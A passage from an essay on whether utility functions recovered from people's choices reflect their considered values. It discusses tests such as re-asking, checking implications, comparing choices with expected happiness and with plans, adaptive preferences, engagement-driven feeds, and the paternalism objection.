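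Sen suggested that people also rank the preference rankings they could have. For example, a smoker might think it better to have the preferences of someone who does not enjoy smoking. The woman with the cigarettes thinks this, unlike her contented neighbour. An analyst could recover her full ranking of cigarettes, sandwiches and everything else in the shop without learning this about her.

Edelman moves still further from preferences, treating values as some of a person's policies for where to direct attention. Choosing to look out for witty things to say reveals more about a person than choosing one joke over another, because the policy determines which jokes come to mind. Some policies are only means to an end, such as watching the road to avoid a crash. Edelman reserves the word "values" for policies that the person sees as part of something they care about, as honesty may be part of a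 good friendship.

Edelman proposes an interview to tell the two apart. The interviewer asks why the policy is wise, and whether the person would be glad to get its benefits without having to follow it. A driver would happily let a machine watch the road, but someone who values honesty with friends would not want a clone to be honest for them. Edelman reports that such signs almost always agree, but gives no data, and the interview would require more self-knowledge and fluency than choosing between two jobs.

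One of Edelman's own examples is a problem for the account. Janet takes a miserable job so that her children can eat. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility for her family, and that is one of her values, her choice expresses that value. If she was desperately looking for any job that would feed them, Edelman counts the choice as less about her values than about her situation. But a mother who is desperate to feed her children surely values their being fed. It would be better to say that her choice reveals little about how she differs from other parents, because parents with very different values would have made it too.

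Edelman's argument about where the options come from is stronger. Ana already had five job offers when the analyst arrived, and the analyst has asked only about those five. What she looked for when she applied, and which jobs she never considered, may reveal as much about her values as where the museum job falls between research and sales. The analyst would have had to start asking earlier to learn this, because more questions about the same five offers wouldn't reveal it.

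## Testing the function against a person's considered values

Ana's answers put the museum at 0.75, so the same answers can't show that 0.75 reflects what she values. For that, the analyst needs evidence that played no part in fitting the function. Four kinds are fairly easy to collect:

| Test | What a failure looks like | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask again after time has passed or she has learned something new | Her ranking changes, and she thinks the old one was wrong | Both interviews may share the same bias |
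| Show her what the function implies for an unfamiliar choice | She rejects the implication, even after thinking it over | She may be deferring to the analyst |
| Compare the function with her separate reports of happiness, or of how large each improvement is | The reports rank the outcomes or the gaps differently | The reports and the choices may rest on the same false belief |
| Compare it with what she chooses for her future self | She plans one thing and does another | Her plans may be no better considered than her impulses |

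A failure means that two pieces of evidence conflict. It doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### Asking again after something has changed

Some of Ana's numbers ought to change when she learns more about the jobs, so the analyst should ask what she now expects the museum job to be like before comparing her old and new numbers. Suppose she describes the same job as before but now rates it 0.5. The change counts against the original function only if she thinks her first answer was a mistake, rather than right for her at the time.

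An unchanged answer is weak evidence if the analyst asked in the same way both times, because the effects of a search procedure can last for weeks. Living with the alternative is a harder test. Economists often value a free service by finding the smallest payment for which someone would give it up for a while. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) compared such valuations of Facebook before and after people went without it. In this randomised experiment, people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. Afterwards they used Facebook much less than before and valued it less.

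Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may overstate how much consumers gain from Facebook. Suppose someone wanted $100 to give it up for a month and, after doing so, wanted only $80 to give it up for another. Each answer could be fully consistent with everything else she said at the time. The later answer is better informed, because she has now experienced a month with Facebook and a month without it. But the month without it may also have changed her tastes, since habits weaken when people stop practising them. And if she cares about following the news, feeling better without Facebook would not settle whether she was right to leave.

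### Showing her an unfamiliar implication

Ana's function implies that she should give up the museum for any gamble that gives her more than a 75% chance of research and otherwise leaves her in sales. Suppose the analyst applies this to a choice she hasn't considered, between the museum and a research contract with a one in five chance that the funding will fall through at once and leave her in sales. The contract's expected utility is 0.8, so the function ranks the contract above the museum.

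Ana might refuse this. If she says that losing a research job would be much worse than never having had one, then "sales" covered two different outcomes, and the analyst can add the missing one and ask her about it. If she can't give a reason but still refuses the next day, the function has failed the test.

Ana's agreement means less if the analyst has just told her that the contract follows from her own answers, so it would be better to let her choose first. The analyst could also mix in a few implications of a different function, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed standard axioms with their opposites. If Ana endorses those as readily as the real ones, her endorsement is no evidence for the function. Even an honest endorsement covers only the choices she has seen, and she can't examine every choice that a utility function implies.

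### Comparing choices with expected happiness

One might expect a function that reflects someone's values to rank highest whatever she thinks would make her happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this on 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. Respondents read about pairs of options, such as a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep, and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most said which option they would choose and which would give them more happiness or satisfaction with life, but some answered only one of the two questions.

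The two answers agreed 83% of the time. When they disagreed, they usually did so in the same direction, as these results from the Cornell students show:

| First option or second option | Happier with the first, but would choose the second | Happier with the second, but would choose the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
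| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 35% | 3% |

(The percentages leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.)

The fruit scenario was a check on the method, because little besides enjoyment could affect that choice. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people chose the money more often than they predicted it would make them happier. When each person answered only one of the two questions, the average gap between choice and predicted happiness was about a third smaller, so seeing both questions together probably caused some of the conflict.

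When the researchers asked the students about choices that conflicted with their own expected happiness, only 7% said they had made a mistake, and 23% thought they would regret the choice. Many explained that they were giving up some happiness for their families or for a long-term goal. The students had also rated the options on eleven other aspects of life. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status all helped explain their choices, even after accounting for their own expected happiness. *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, a UCLA Anderson Review article about this research, raises the possibility that scientists who treat such choices as mistakes are misreading what people want.

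That seems right for many of these cases, and it limits what we can learn from the test. Expected happiness was easily the best single predictor of choice, but it did worst in the career scenario, which is the kind of decision Ana faces. There it explained 24% of the variation in students' choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this to 37%. If Ana's utility is higher for research than for teaching, but she expects to be happier as a teacher, the analyst should ask what else she hopes to get from research. The function fails the test only if she can't name anything she thinks is worth the lost happiness.

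Whether a person passes the test may also depend on how much money is at stake. Some of the Denver patients chose between leaving a legacy and earning more, at three different levels of income. Among those whose answers changed sensibly as the income rose, 22% had a conflict between choice and happiness at one or more levels, but an average of only 12% had one at any given level. An analyst who tested only one income would have missed almost half of the people with a conflict.

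### Comparing gambles with judged improvements

The analyst can also ask Ana directly about the gaps on her scale. Her function fails this test if, say, she thinks the step from sales to the civil service is a much bigger improvement than the step from the museum to research, since it makes the two equal. (Whether utility ought to measure such gains is a separate dispute.)

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, compared the two kinds of answer for money. They interviewed 50 economics students in France one at a time and dropped three who seemed not to understand the task. First they used the trade-off method to find six steps of equal utility, starting at 5,000 French francs (about $830). Then they asked for amounts separated by improvements that felt equally large, with no gamble involved. The average results were close:

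| Steps above 5,000 francs | Amount from gambles | Amount from judged improvements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the gambles) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. To check that the study could detect a difference, the researchers also asked 34 of the students for certainty equivalents. Gambles with a one-third chance of the better prize gave the same utilities as before. Gambles with a two-thirds chance gave clearly different utilities when the researchers assumed expected utility, but the difference disappeared when they gave the two-thirds chance a weight of 0.51, in line with earlier estimates of probability weighting.

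This suggests that some of the conflict between gambles and judged improvements comes from how analysts interpret the gambles. The traveller's case fits this, because correcting for probability weighting lowered Bangkok's utility to 0.57, near the halfway point where the traveller placed it.

The study is less reassuring about any one person, because it compared group averages and the individual answers were too noisy to test. All the judged amounts after the first step were higher than the amounts from gambles, so a larger sample might have shown a real difference. The gambles were hypothetical because the sums were too large to pay out. Abdellaoui and colleagues also note that trade-off questions already rely on a person's sense of how large an improvement is, so the two methods were not fully independent. Certainty equivalents are a better check on Ana's judgements because their format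 is less similar to that of the judgement questions.

### When what people say differs from what they do

Both comparisons use people's reports to test their choices, but the reports may be wrong. Economists call the difference between what people say they would choose and what they actually choose hypothetical bias. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn from such reports without assuming they are accurate.

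In one example, a job-seeker says there is a 90% chance that she would take a job, whatever it pays. Another says 90% if the wage is high and 10% if it isn't. Both may overstate how willing they are to work, but their answers still show that the second cares more about pay. The analyst can therefore use the answers to group similar people, and then look at what each group actually does.

Méango and colleagues applied this to health and retirement. People in poor health may also differ from healthy people in how much they like leisure, so comparing how many in each group have stopped working could be misleading. In 2016, a large American survey asked some people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and if it was poor. The 2018 survey recorded their actual health and whether they were working. The method compares people who gave the same answers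 in 2016 but turned out to have different health, then averages the results over the whole population.

Based on what people said, poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what they did were lower, though higher for people in their fifties than for those closer to retirement age. The combined estimates were close to those based on behaviour. If the stated chances capture the hidden differences that matter, then the bias in what people said was a bigger problem here than those differences.

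So when Ana's words and choices conflict, the analyst shouldn't assume that her words are closer to her values. The method can't settle her case, because it needs data on many people and is designed to estimate what people will do, which may differ from what they want. For example, someone who stops work because of her health may strongly wish she could carry on.

### Choosing for a later self

Some respondents in Benjamin and colleagues' happiness survey also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28% of cases, this differed from the option they thought they would choose. People often expect to act against their own plans, so an analyst can learn from comparing what Ana chooses in January for June with what she chooses when June arrives.

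Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model what happens when an analyst ignores this conflict. Their analyst is an online platform that wants to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has emptied. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

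In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. An item in the feed is worth v on average to the forward-looking side while its interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that this side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive side, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Once the forward-looking side has lost interest, the user stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average and gets nothing in return. For someone who opens the app,

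average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The forward-looking side decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if the net value is positive. With v at 2 and W at 1, different feeds have these results:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
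| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The user stays equally long on the second and third feeds, so the platform can't use visit length to tell them apart, although one is worth nine times as much to her as the other. If the platform keeps making the feed harder to leave, her visits get longer until she suddenly quits.

Making content harder to resist can benefit the user. If it also made each item more enjoyable, so that v was 2 + 0.8p, her net value would be highest at a p of 0.5, where she would watch six items when she wanted five. A platform that tried only to eliminate unwanted viewing would give her a worse feed, and it could meet that aim if she never opened the app.

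Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several outside checks. The platform can ask users how long they want to stay and compare their answers with how long they actually stay, or ask how satisfied they were after long and short visits. It can check whether fewer people come as visits get longer. It can also insert a break, which gives the user's forward-looking side a chance to leave. If many users leave at the break, or choose to add breaks to their own feeds, the platform has evidence that its content is hard to stop watching.

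The model makes a normative assumption, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed an analyst can't avoid, that the forward-looking side's preferences are the person's real ones. This is easy to accept for someone who has asked for breaks, but plans can also be mistaken. Ana might sign up in January for a lecture every Saturday in June because she likes to think of herself as studious. Plans can also depend on how someone feels when making them. Hungry workers, for example, chose unhealthier snacks for the following week. If Ana's plan and her later choice differ, the analyst should ask her about both again when neither is imminent.

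### Preferences that pass every test

Suppose Ana's aunt left school at twelve because her village didn't educate girls beyond that age. Now fifty, she cleans offices, and a charity offers her a paid place on a bookkeeping course. She turns it down. She ranks cleaning above bookkeeping however the analyst asks the question, and gives the same answers a year later. She accepts what her utility function implies, says she is content, and makes the same choice for next year as for today.

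The aunt's function passes all four tests. But she may have stopped wanting an education because she couldn't have one, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive, and Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is a standard discussion of them. Amartya Sen used this problem to criticise measures of welfare based on desire or happiness, since people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want little and be content with little. If deprivation has lowered both the aunt's hopes and what it takes to content her, her choices and her reported happiness will agree, but neither will be independent evidence for the other.

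A preference isn't discredited just because it adapted to circumstances. A runner who injures her knee may come to love coaching, and few people would say that she doesn't really value it. There would be more reason to doubt the aunt's preference if it disappeared once she understood how it arose and had tried the alternative. The analyst could arrange for her to spend a week on the course and meet women who started it at her age. If she then wanted to enrol, the old function probably missed something, though the week might also have given her a new interest. If she still preferred cleaning, the case for calling her preference adaptive would be weaker, but it would remain, because a week may be too short to undo what she has believed about herself for almost forty years.

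Other people choose consistently because their circumstances leave them few alternatives. Edelman notes that a company can make people need its product for things they once did without it, as when they come to need a car to get to work. A commuter's petrol purchases could fit a utility function perfectly, even if she would rather live in a town where she could walk. A student might demand $50 to leave a social network that all her friends use, but be glad if it closed for everyone. Her choices show what the network is worth to her while her friends are on it. Edelman suggests asking people whether they wish their choice had been different. The commuter and the student would probably say yes, but the aunt might say no.

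### The paternalism objection

The aunt knows more about her own life than an analyst who doubts her preference does, and she has met every standard of consistency and reflection that Ana was asked to meet. To insist that bookkeeping would suit her values better, the analyst has to rely on a view of what makes a life go well that she may not share. Edelman, who wants to replace revealed preference, accepts that any alternative has to avoid imposing "better values" from above. The danger of imposing values is greater here because the people whose preferences others call adaptive are often poor and have often been overruled.

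The evidence that a person's choices misrepresent their values may also be less reliable than the choices themselves. People can say they would give up social media or keep working through an illness without having to do it, whereas their choices show what they do when they have to give something up. Reports of well-being also depend on the questionnaire. In Benjamin and colleagues' happiness survey, aspects of life seemed to matter more to people's choices when they were listed earlier, and happiness seemed to matter less as one of twelve items than on its own.

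These are good reasons not to overrule someone who fails a test, but weaker reasons not to run it, since the analyst can tell her about the conflict. If Ana would take the research job but expects to be happier teaching, she can decide how to interpret that, and the analyst doesn't have to judge whether her choice or her forecast is the better guide.

A platform can't hand every decision back in this way, because it has to put something in the feed. A policy of respecting users' choices doesn't determine what to show, either. Someone who adds breaks to her feed and then watches for an hour has made two conflicting choices, and ranking videos by viewing time counts only the second. Letting her decide in advance how hard the feed should be to leave would respect both choices better, as long as she could change the setting later.

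The charity could keep the place open and ask the aunt again next year. That respects her refusal without treating it as conclusive evidence of what she values, and it does her no harm if she meant it.
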